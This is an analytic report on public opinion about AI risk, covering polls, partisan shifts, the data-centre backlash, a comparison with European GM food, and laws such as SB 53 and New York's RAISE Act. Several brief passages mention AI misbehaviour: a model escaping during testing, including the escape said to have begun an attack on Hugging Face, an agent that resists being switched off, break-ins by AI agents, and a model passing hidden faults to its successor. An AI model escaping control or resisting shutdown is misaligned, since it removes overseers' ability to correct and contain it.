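| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
| The same, ages 18 to 29 (Gallup) | | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | | 42% | | | 61% |
| The same, conservatives (YouGov) | | 45% | | | 44% |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | | | 19% | | 30% |

Gallup's figures are the best evidence that unease about AI can fade. Opinion improved between 2023 and 2025, presumably because many people who had been negative became used to the technology, but the improvement was almost gone by 2026. Comparing only 2023 and 2026 would therefore make opinion look stable.

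Young adults were more negative in 2025 than in 2023, so older adults must have become more positive by more than the total suggests. Then both groups became more negative. However, the question was about harm in general, and someone who decides that chatbots are useful can still fear extinction.

Among liberals that fear has lasted and grown, but it is less clear that it would have lasted without the steady news from 2023 to 2026 of new models, new warnings and eventually real break-ins by AI agents. The nearly unchanged figures for conservatives, 45% and 44%, are also ambiguous because they could represent the same people or largely different ones.

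Growing anger may matter more than growing worry, because anger was the only emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's British trial. But in a Rutgers survey, half of Americans said they were worried and only 30% said they were angry. Daily users of AI were about as likely to be worried (48%) as everyone else, so using AI every day does not seem to reassure people.

### Did concern about loss of control halve?

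According to a 2026 forum post, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If true, this would show that the worry most relevant to existential risk is very fragile. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, described this concern in a 2025 paper as "holding steady" at around 60%.

The post cites Seismic's survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries as the source for the fall. Seismic ran that survey only once, in June 2025. Measuring a change over two years would require comparing it with an earlier poll, which probably used a different question or sample.

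The press release for Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the report on the survey, lists no such fall. It gives 67% as the share of parents who would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI. Someone may have confused the two figures, though this is a guess. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey as an example of concern at around 60%, so if it also produced the 36%, that figure must come from a different question, perhaps a stricter one.

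The halving is therefore unreliable. The claim of steadiness is only slightly more reliable, because it rests on "various polls" rather than one repeated question, and polls with different wordings can land near 60% by coincidence. Together, the polls support the more modest claim that in 2025 a majority expressed concern about loss of control when a pollster raised it. Even if the same question had repeatedly produced 60%, the result could still have the problem in the example above.

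### When worry takes sides

In 2023 liberals were slightly less concerned than conservatives about AI ending humanity, but by 2026 they were 17 points more concerned. The size of the gap varies widely with the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reports that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans told YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious. Roser's figures include mild concern, while YouGov's count only the strongest answer, so the parties seem to agree that AI is worrying but disagree about how much.

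Democrats and Republicans have also moved in the same direction on some policies. Between spring and summer 2026, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose slightly in both parties, to 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. Fortune reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI, so neither has yet become identified with the issue.

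Party division could make a person's worry firmer. If Maria's friends, favourite newspaper and senator all say that AI is dangerous, she hears the reasons for worrying repeatedly, and dropping the worry would set her apart from people she likes. She may also distrust a counterargument because it comes from the other side. None of this requires a causal story, so party division would affect David's worry in the same way.

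But worry that rests on a party's position can change when that position does. Republican voters turned sharply against free-trade agreements in 2016, once Donald Trump campaigned against them. On AI, Rutgers found in late 2024 that 56% of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. Trump then returned to the White House, several heads of AI companies courted him, and by 2026 Democrats were the more worried party. This suggests that people were partly reacting to which party seemed allied with AI companies, although Democrats may also have been reacting to events.

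Party division probably protects worry from opponents' arguments but exposes it to a change of mind among the party's own leaders. It also makes policy less secure, even if no individual changes their mind, because the other party can repeal a law it never supported once it wins power. An experiment could test the effect of leaders' views on individuals by telling a random half of Democrats that leading Democrats opposed an AI law, then comparing how much support for the law fell among those with and without a causal story.

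### What a change of wording does

If people have a firm view, small changes to a question shouldn't matter much. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) put versions of other pollsters' questions to 2,444 American adults, which makes a useful comparison:

| Question | Rethink Priorities | Other pollster |
|---|---|---|
| Pause some AI research | 51% for, 25% against | 58–61% for, 19–23% against (YouGov) |
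| Regulate AI as the US regulates drugs | 70% for, 21% against | 55% for, 41% against (Monmouth University) |
| Good or harm from AI | 48% more good, 31% more harm | 9% more good, 41% more harm (Monmouth University) |

Support for a pause held up fairly well. Rethink Priorities found less support than YouGov and suggested that its more neutral wording was the reason. Its question said that "some" technology leaders had called for a pause and that others disagreed, while one version of YouGov's question said more than 1,000 had called for one. The wording may explain the difference, but YouGov still found 60% support with another version that included the opposing view.

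The larger differences are harder to explain. The two questions about regulating AI like drugs were very similar, yet the results differ by 15 points, so sampling or timing must also matter. For the question about good and harm, Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which could make people imagine a hostile machine. Rethink Priorities itself suggested that such polls may collect "pseudo-opinions", which is close to what Converse suspected.

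Offering a middle option also changes the results. Roser compared five surveys from 2026 that all used random samples. When Quinnipiac made people choose between good and harm in March, 55% said harm and 34% said good. Gallup let people say that AI did equal amounts of both, and 52% did, while 39% said harm and 9% said good. The questions differ in other ways, but it seems that many people pick a side only when they have to. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in every survey, so the direction of opinion is more robust than any percentage.

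Questions that mention a drawback or an alternative are closer to the choices a legislature faces. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. In September CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. Another survey from the end of that month found that 58% of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all. The results are compatible, because a person can want better chatbots and no superintelligence. But most voters might no longer be opposed if they were asked which of today's research projects should end.

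Polls on a California bill show how much wording can change support for AI regulation. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive AI models test them for catastrophic risks and take precautions. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled Californians three times that summer. It described the bill in terms of safety tests and liability for catastrophes, and found support of 59%, 65% and 70%. In its own poll, the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told people about a new state agency, heavy fines on small start-ups and jobs leaving California, and found 28% in favour and 46% against. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

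Most respondents probably knew little about SB 1047 beyond what the question told them, so each pollster in effect supplied a causal story along with the question. The Chamber's story was weak because the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small start-ups could afford. A voter who knew that could have discounted the warning about fines. But a voter can know how AI could cause a catastrophe without knowing how the bill works, so Maria might have been misled as easily as David.

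### How much AI counts at the ballot box

Even firm opinions affect elections only if voters care enough about the issue. In 2023, nearly half of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI might end the human race. But in a Rethink Priorities survey that year, 72% said that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. In 2025, Seismic asked people in five countries about important problems, and AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

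AI had become a more important issue to the public by 2026, but its ranking depended on what people were comparing. GZERO Media reported in June that just over a third of people in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Among American voters that month, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. Someone can reasonably expect AI to be a huge problem by 2031 and still vote in 2026 based on food prices.

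Shortly before the November midterms, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported the survey in which 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed building superintelligence. In the same survey, 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over such a system. The headline goes further than the evidence, because voters can oppose superintelligence without choosing a candidate on that issue.

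There still seems to be no published measure of how many people chose on that basis. The election results can't show this, because Democrats were having a good year anyway. Where rival candidates promised similar AI policies, as in the Manhattan primary, even a voter who cared only about AI had little reason to prefer one over another.

A small group of voters could still have mattered. Suppose 5% of voters in a district choose their candidate because of AI, and 70% of them pick the one who wants stricter rules. Compared with an even split, that adds two percentage points to the candidate's margin (5% × (0.7 − 0.3)), which is enough to decide a close race. To find such voters, pollsters would have to survey people soon after the election, while they remember what decided their vote, and ask them about it before mentioning AI.

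### Genetically modified food in Europe

Europe's opposition to genetically modified (GM) food is the best evidence that people can keep opposing a danger without understanding it. In the 1990s the EU's regular opinion surveys included the statement that ordinary tomatoes do not contain genes, while genetically modified ones do. Only about a third of respondents knew it was false. Yet in 2010 opponents of GM food still outnumbered supporters by about three to one.

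The rules lasted as well. The EU approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and then required labels on food in which more than 0.9% of an ingredient was genetically modified. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled against the delays in approvals, but consumers remained hostile. A 2015 law let member states ban farmers from growing GM crops that the EU had approved, and more than half did so for at least part of their territory. EU farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain.

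British opposition to GM food was not inevitable. In 1996 supermarkets sold a clearly labelled GM tomato paste that was cheaper than the ordinary kind, and at first it sold well. But in March of that year, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. This gave many people a reason to doubt officials when they then said that GM food was safe.

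In *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (2001), Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues reported on focus groups in five countries and found that mistakes about genes did not explain people's objections. Participants had no sound account of the biology, but they asked who needed GM food, who would profit and who would be responsible if something went wrong. They judged the answers by how companies and governments had behaved before, which gave them an account of how institutions fail.

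That weakens the comparison with David. Many Europeans had a wrong mechanism or a causal story about institutions, and he may have neither. False confidence may also have helped their worry last. In a 2019 study of Americans, French and Germans, Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that the strongest opponents of GM food knew the least about science and genetics but thought they understood GM food best. People who know they can't explain a danger might be easier to reassure.

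Shoppers could also reject GM food easily. Ordinary tomatoes were available at much the same price, labels showed people what to avoid, and supermarkets dropped GM ingredients from their own brands once customers objected. Greenpeace and other groups kept campaigning, and national governments could block approvals in Brussels. AI is harder to refuse, because employers, search companies and phone makers build it into things people already use, and many people find it helpful. Americans who distrust AI companies as Europeans distrusted Monsanto have fewer ways to act on that distrust.

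The European rules were also less complete than they looked. The EU imports millions of tonnes of GM soya a year for animal feed, and shops can sell the resulting meat, milk and eggs without a label. Concern may have weakened too. In 2010, 66% of EU citizens said they were worried about GM food when asked about it specifically. In 2019, 27% picked it when asked to choose their main food-safety concerns from a list. The change of question must account for much of the difference, so the two figures don't measure how far concern fell.

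Some of the rules on GM crops are now loosening. England passed a law in 2023 that eased them for gene-edited plants whose changes could also have come from traditional breeding. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt many such plants from the EU's GM rules, with labels on the seeds but not on the food. Older kinds of GM crop are still strictly regulated. A shopper who has opposed GM food for thirty years may still oppose it, but she would need to know what the breeders changed to judge whether the exemption matters.

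## Which policies the worry demands and whether they reach the danger

A worried person can support a policy without knowing whether it would prevent the harm they fear. Three questions help to find out:

1. Which harm prompted the demand?
2. Which causal link does the demand assume, meaning which step does it treat as leading to the harm?
3. Does the policy's lever act on that link?

An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The harm is the humiliation and blackmail of real people, many of them schoolgirls. The ban is based on the assumption that the apps cause this harm by letting someone with no skill make such a picture in seconds. Removing the apps addresses that cause, although a determined person can still run image software at home.

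A policy can pass this test and still be a bad idea, because it might cost too much or go unenforced. Two people can also make the same demand because they fear different harms, so Maria's demand might pass while her neighbour's fails.

| Demand | Harm behind it | Link it assumes | Does the lever act on that link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards | Anything from bad advice to loss of control | Companies release unsafe systems because no outsider checks them | Yes, if the tests look for that harm and failing them has consequences |
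| A pause on powerful systems | Loss of control or misuse | Companies build systems faster than anyone can check them | Yes, while it lasts and if it covers all the competitors |
| Limits on chatbots for children | Self-harm and emotional dependence | Chatbots built to keep children talking encourage harmful behaviour | Yes, if companies can tell who is a child |
| The EU ban on nudification apps | Fake sexual pictures of real people | Apps let anyone make one | Yes for apps, no for software people run themselves |
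| The November 2026 lawsuit | Threats to humanity | Companies develop systems that their own leaders call dangerous | Only if the court orders a halt, and only for the companies sued |
| Opposition to data centres | Noise, water use, electricity bills or AI itself | A new building nearby brings the harm | It depends on the harm |

Whether the policy in the first row reaches the danger depends heavily on details that no poll covers. A law that only required testing chatbots for rude answers would fit the independent safety standards that Quinnipiac University asked about, but it would do nothing about an agent that resists being switched off.

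On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The lawsuit is unusual because the non-profits will have to defend a causal story against the companies' lawyers. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Those warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but they don't explain how selling chatbots in California leads to a catastrophe. The court could also decide the case on narrower grounds without addressing that question.

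### The data centre backlash

Public feeling has affected decisions most directly on data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind AI. By the summer of 2026, local opposition to them had risen from 49% to 61%, and only 14% of adults favoured new ones in their area, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

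Measured opposition to data centers depends on how the question is asked. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports 71% opposed in March, while Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports 49% during the same weeks. Most of the gap is probably because Gallup's question mentioned AI and 30% of Annenberg's respondents chose a neutral answer. Gallup also found that only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

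Opinion has changed most visibly in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state. In 2023, 69% of voters there said they would be comfortable with a new one in their community, but by 2026 that had fallen to 35%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia voter support for new data centers collapses*. Support for tax breaks for data centres that create at least 1,000 jobs fell from 61% to 37%, The Spokesman-Review reports. The day before the poll came out, Prince William County gave up its legal defence of a planned 37-building campus.

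*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium. It stops permits for up to a year for data centres that draw 50 megawatts or more (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*). *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that voters decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres by 4 November and chose tighter control in 46 of them. People in places that hold such votes are usually already angry, so the results overstate national support for tighter control.

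### What opponents object to

When Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, half mentioned resource use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining reasons were about AI itself. On this evidence, the backlash is mainly an ordinary dispute about living near a large industrial site.

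A Harvard poll from November 2025 supports that reading. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that the biggest question for many people is how a data centre would affect life in their community. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) adds that people supported data centres less than car factories and warehouses but more than petrochemical plants, and that quality of life counted twice as much as electricity prices in explaining their views.

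Later polls suggest that feelings about AI matter more than people's stated reasons imply. In May 2026 the consulting firm Milltown Partners, which advises AI companies, surveyed 6,872 registered voters. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that 34% would oppose a data centre near their home, but 49% wanted a moratorium on building them. If people only wanted to protect their own neighbourhood, more would oppose a nearby data centre than support a moratorium. Only 8% of the opponents knew of a data centre near where they lived.

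In August, the polling firm Public First asked people about data centres with different uses. Support exceeded opposition by 18 points for centres used for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, but opposition led by 2 points for centres used to train AI models, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). The foundation is a think tank that technology companies help to fund. Data centres for streaming also need land, power and cooling, so the 20-point difference must come largely from what people think of AI, although some may also assume that AI centres are bigger.

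Researchers at the University of Virginia compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills in a randomised experiment. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three but treat a decision about a data centre as a vote on the AI industry. The monitor's summary gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how strong the pattern was.

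The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports 57% opposition to a local data centre with no AI-specific rules and 38% to the same one with safety guardrails. Guardrails on AI don't reduce a data centre's noise or water use, so this looks like further evidence that many opponents really object to AI. The institute favours regulation, though, and a description such as "no AI-specific rules" encourages people to say no. A better test would offer some respondents a benefit unrelated to AI, such as a new school, to see whether any concession lowers opposition as much.

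The stated reasons can be sincere despite these findings. Someone can dislike AI and also worry about the water supply, and when a pollster asks about a building, water is the reason that fits the question. A planning board can also act on concerns about water. In a separate report, ITIF (2026) calls water a "convenient hook" for opposition to AI, because objections about water let opponents use permit processes and hearings to delay a project.

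The experiment on environmental messages by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, published by the labour economics institute IZA, also shows how large the effects were. People read that AI harms the environment, that it helps, or nothing, and their answers ran from −100 to 100:

| What people rated | Average with no text | Change after the negative text | Change after the positive text |
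|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | 8.5 | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | +5.4 | −4.2 (not significant) |

The texts changed what people believed far more than what they wanted the government to do. Support for regulation was already high, which may have left fewer people to persuade. The negative text was about energy and emissions, but it also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points. The positive text, which was mostly about saving energy in buildings, made people more willing to pay for a chatbot. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people group very different technologies together as "AI". If so, an argument about electricity can make people more afraid of AI in general without giving them a clearer idea of how AI could do harm.

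### Electricity bills

Until recently, the evidence suggested that data centres lowered household electricity bills, although the belief that they raise them is plausible. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that for every 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity, average residential prices fell by about 0.4%. Between 2019 and 2024, the average customer lived in a state where capacity grew by 160%, which on this estimate made rates about 6% lower than they would have been without that growth. For a household with a $160 monthly bill, that is roughly $10 a month.

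Prices can fall because much of a bill pays for power lines, substations and other things whose cost hardly changes with use. If a new customer buys a lot of electricity and the grid has room, everyone else pays a smaller share of those costs. Prices fall only if serving the new customer costs less per unit of electricity than the current average.

Data centre companies may choose states where power is cheap, which would make data centres appear to lower prices. Watten and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using the length of interstate highways planned for each state in 1947. The plan helps predict where data centres went, and nobody drew it up with today's electricity prices in mind. The method fails if highways affected prices in some other way, for example by attracting factories, so the researchers adjusted for each state's population and economic output. The highway plan is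 also a fairly weak predictor of data centres, though the result holds up in a statistical test designed for weak predictors. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute funded mainly by electricity companies.

Their data end in 2024, and they warn that limits on supply could reverse the effect. That seems to have happened in the region run by PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states, including Virginia. PJM uses auctions to pay power plants to be available in future years, and data centres have driven up the price. PJM's independent monitor estimates that existing and expected data centres accounted for 9% of the wholesale price of power from January to July, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour (Utility Dive, 2026). A household that uses a megawatt-hour a month would pay about $10 more a month if its supplier passed on the full amount. Over the last four auctions,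 data centres accounted for 46% of the charges, or $29.4 billion (Utility Dive, 2026).

Retail electricity prices are rising nationally too. In 2025 they rose 2.5% faster than inflation, after years of roughly keeping pace with it, according to E&E News' *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*. That figure includes every cause, from storms to the price of gas, so it doesn't show how much data centers contributed.

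The most detailed estimate of future costs comes from a model of Texas. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) added all 371 announced Texas projects to the state's grid as it might look in 2030. In their main case, residential costs in the peak season rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for the same household. With other years' weather, the rise ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents. Companies will probably not build every project they announce, so these figures are more useful for seeing where the cost comes from than for predicting a bill.

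Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase, and charges for new transmission lines accounted for the rest. Nearly eight in ten Virginia voters want data centres to pay extra fees for the demand they create, according to Orlando (2026), in *VCU POLL*. Such a fee targets the right part of the problem, since it changes who pays. But if it covered only the new transmission lines, households would still bear most of the increase. In the Texas model, letting companies build gas plants beside the data centres cut the rise to 0.92 cents, but it also put more gas plants near people's homes.

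### Water

Data centres take about 0.3% of the public water supply in the United States, according to the University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia*. Withdrawals vary widely by site, from 270 gallons to 3.9 million gallons a day (Pacific Institute, 2026). The smallest site uses about as much as one American family, and the largest about as much as 13,000. At a typical site, 74% of the water does not return to the local basin.

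Annual totals can also fail to show when a shortage would occur. Danelski, writing for the University of California, describes a study of whether local utilities can supply enough water, a question that reports on yearly use leave out. A town may have plenty of water over a year and still run short on a hot afternoon, when the data centre needs the most cooling and residents are watering their gardens.

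The fear of losing water is well founded in some places and mistaken in others, and residents often can't find out which is true where they live because companies' reporting of their water use is patchy. A rule requiring developers to publish their expected peak use before applying for a permit would help residents more than a national statistic does.

### What a local ban stops and what it moves

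A local ban on data centres works well against harms that stay near the building. If a town refuses one, its residents will not hear the fans, lose farmland, or have to supply it with water from their wells. Another town may get the noise instead, but the people who asked for the ban have what they wanted.

Bills are different because neighbouring towns buy power in the same wholesale market. Zhou and colleagues tested this by placing the same 5 gigawatts of new demand at six locations in Texas. When companies could build the necessary plants and power lines, the average wholesale price across the state rose by $4.10 to $4.60 per megawatt-hour wherever the data centres went. A county that turns data centres away will pay nearly the same increase if they open elsewhere in Texas, but it won't collect the property tax.

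A ban can make the regional problem worse. Without new infrastructure, putting the 5 gigawatts in Houston left 34.5 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet over a season. The shortfall was more than 500 times larger at Childress, a small town with weak connections to the rest of the grid. If protests push projects out of well-connected areas, everyone may end up paying for longer power lines. A town's ban also does not protect rivers beside distant power stations, which use about 12 times as much water to supply data centres as the data centres use for cooling, according to ITIF.

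A local ban on data centres does almost nothing for someone who fears losing a job to AI, because the software that replaces a clerk in Ohio can run in Texas or Norway. A statewide or national ban would be harder to avoid, but in a survey by Caltech's Linde Center for Science, Society, and Policy, some respondents did not realise that such a ban would also stop a data centre in their own county.

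### Less computing power, slower AI

Someone who fears loss of control could welcome these bans even if every protester cared only about noise. Companies need huge numbers of chips to train the most capable models, the chips need buildings and electricity, and refusing permits limits both. On this argument, a shortage of computing power would slow the development of these models, including any that companies never release.

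The size of the effect depends on how much computing power the bans really remove. Suppose the amount available to AI companies would otherwise grow by a factor *g* each year, and bans permanently reduce it by a share *f*. The companies then reach any given level later by

ln(1 / (1 − *f*)) / ln *g* years

If computing power doubles every year (*g* = 2), a 20% cut causes a delay of about four months. If three quarters of the blocked projects reopen elsewhere, the cut shrinks to 5% and the delay to about four weeks. A national moratorium that stopped all growth for a year would cause a delay of up to a year.

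By October, according to the National Security Institute, public opposition had stalled or blocked more than $100 billion of projects. Nobody seems to have counted how much of that capacity companies built elsewhere. Companies can also protect their most advanced work by shifting their remaining chips from customers to training, so the bans might slow public chatbots before they slow the models that worry specialists. A delay makes people safer only if somebody uses the time, for instance to work out how to check what an agent is trying to do.

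The protesters' reasons determine which concession will end a ban. New York's pause is for designing rules that protect "ratepayers, the environment, the energy grid and communities". A company that brings its own power supply and recycles its water will have answered those objections, and can then train any model it likes in the building. Officials could instead require companies to follow AI safety rules to get permits, and the AI Policy Institute's poll suggests that many voters would accept that trade. But a county planning board can't judge whether a model is safe, so a state or national government would have to make that judgment.

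### Dangers with no building to picket

People can photograph a data centre, complain about it at a council meeting and vote on it, but they can't do that with an AI model that a company uses only internally. Such a model could still do serious harm if it escaped during a test, helped a few employees gain power that nobody else can check, or passed hidden faults to the next model it helps to build.

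The attack on Hugging Face began with an escape of this kind, so an outside test required by law before a product went on sale would have come too late to prevent it.

Some popular demands would cover internal models, though mostly by accident. One option in Quinnipiac's September poll was to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and "developing" includes models that nobody outside the company has seen. The November lawsuit also targets development. But labels on AI pictures, limits on chatbots for children and the EU's nudification ban all concern things that reach the public. It seems no pollster has asked people what rules should apply to a model before its release, so it is hard to say whether they want any.

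The theft of an AI model is just as easy to overlook, because a thief who copies its files leaves the originals in place, and nobody protests about weak passwords. Yet a stolen model has none of its owner's safeguards, so security is one of the more useful ways to prevent misuse. Reagan's question about *WarGames* led to rules on computer security because the film had made a break-in visible, but nothing has yet done the same for model theft.

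### Does vague fear produce panic rules?

Critics call an intense fear of a new technology a "technopanic" when it is out of proportion to the harm. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who opposes most technology regulation, argued in a 2013 paper that exaggerated threats lead politicians to restrict a technology before anyone knows whether it is harmful. As a result, he argued, the public loses benefits it never learns about.

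*Panic! At the Data Center*, a column in the Washington Examiner, says the backlash against data centres "borders on mass hysteria" and rests mostly on misinformation. Its main example is Loudoun County in Virginia, one of the country's richest counties, which has had large numbers of data centres for decades. On bills, the evidence up to 2024 supports the column. But in November 2026 Loudoun stopped approving new data centres and substations for 12 months (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*). Fear of the unknown can't easily explain the pause, since people there have the most experience of data centres.

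*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the LessWrong forum, takes the opposite view. It argues that people notice what is happening to them and to people they know, and that it is sensible to fear for one's job, or for humanity, given what AI can do. This usefully corrects the idea that public opinion is only mood, but it doesn't show that the same people will choose a suitable rule.

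A California bill on chatbots for children is a better test of the critique than the data centre pauses, most of which are temporary. Several teenagers had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and their parents sued the companies and spoke out publicly. In September 2025 the state legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if it could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. No company can rule that out for a language model, so the bill came close to a ban. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October for that reason. On the same day he signed a narrower bill, SB 243, which requires companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine.

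Thierer's supporters could fairly call AB 1064 too broad, since it might have kept children from using chatbot tutors as well as dangerous companion chatbots. But the fear behind the bill was specific. The parents had transcripts, a named product and an account of how one conversation led to the next. Here a detailed causal story produced a sweeping bill, so vagueness can't be the only source of overreaction. The bill may not have been so excessive either. About two weeks after the veto, Character.AI, the best-known companion service, announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, though the lawsuits it faced gave it other reasons to be cautious.

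### Who fills in the details

A different criticism is that vague worry gives politicians a reason to pass a law but no reason to care what it contains. Companies care a great deal and can afford to send representatives to every meeting. On this view, the industry ends up deciding what the law does, even if the law has a name that reassures the public.

New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores co-wrote, fits this description fairly well. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a catastrophe, such as a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it for months. Governor Hochul signed it in December after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite much of it along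 the lines of a weaker California law. The rewrite removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

Public worry helped the bill's sponsors, who could cite polls in which large majorities wanted regulation. But it did little to protect the clause that mattered most to people who fear a catastrophe. Someone who had told a pollster that AI needed rules could have been satisfied by the news in December that New York now had some.

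Lobbying doesn't explain all the changes. Hochul wanted New York's rules to resemble California's, and that month President Trump had ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws it considered too burdensome. The sponsors also kept some provisions the companies might have preferred to lose, including a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

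The EU quickly banned AI nudification, a harm with visible victims, but delayed rules against harms that are harder to see. In November 2025, after many companies had asked for a delay, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. That winter, users of the chatbot Grok made huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real women and children, and lawmakers added the nudification ban to the same package. The high-risk duties moved from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. Few voters would recognise a discriminatory hiring system if it rejected them, and hardly any protested about the delay.

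### Leaving the lever to specialists

Passengers want planes not to crash, but they leave the inspection schedule to engineers. Voters might likewise tell the government to make AI safer and let specialists work out how. If this works, David's lack of a causal story matters very little.

Many voters do want someone else to manage the danger. For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts. More than half of each group wanted international treaties, intergovernmental organisations or non-profits to manage the risks of advanced AI, while about 26% of the voters and 15% of the experts would leave it to technology companies. But voters were much keener than experts to slow AI down, so if they hand the decision to specialists like these, they may get a well-designed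 policy whose aim they don't share. Only 120 of the 8,000 experts the researchers contacted took part. They had written machine-learning papers, so specialists in safety or law might have answered differently.

Delegation also requires trust. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a 2023 survey and found that people were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI if they trusted the government more or saw greater risks, and less likely if they trusted AI companies. Someone who fears AI and also distrusts the government has no obvious choice of whom to delegate to, which may be one reason international bodies were so popular in the other survey. Almost no such body has power over AI companies, so preferring one requires no sacrifice and commits nobody to a particular rule.

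California's SB 53 is the closest thing to a trial of delegation. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked academics and policy specialists to advise the state on how to regulate the most advanced models. They published their final report in June 2025, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, used their recommendations in SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers among their employees.

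The law also covers a danger that the public had not asked about. Large developers have to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and send summaries of the results to the state's emergency office. General worry about AI had helped make some law likely, and people who knew how AI companies work ensured that it covered unreleased models.

The same history shows that voters who don't follow a bill's details can lose provisions they want. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire independent auditors from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the final vote. Most Americans say they want outside checks, but the law mainly makes companies write their own safety plans and penalises them for breaking their promises. To object in time, voters would have had to know the difference between publishing a plan and passing an audit.
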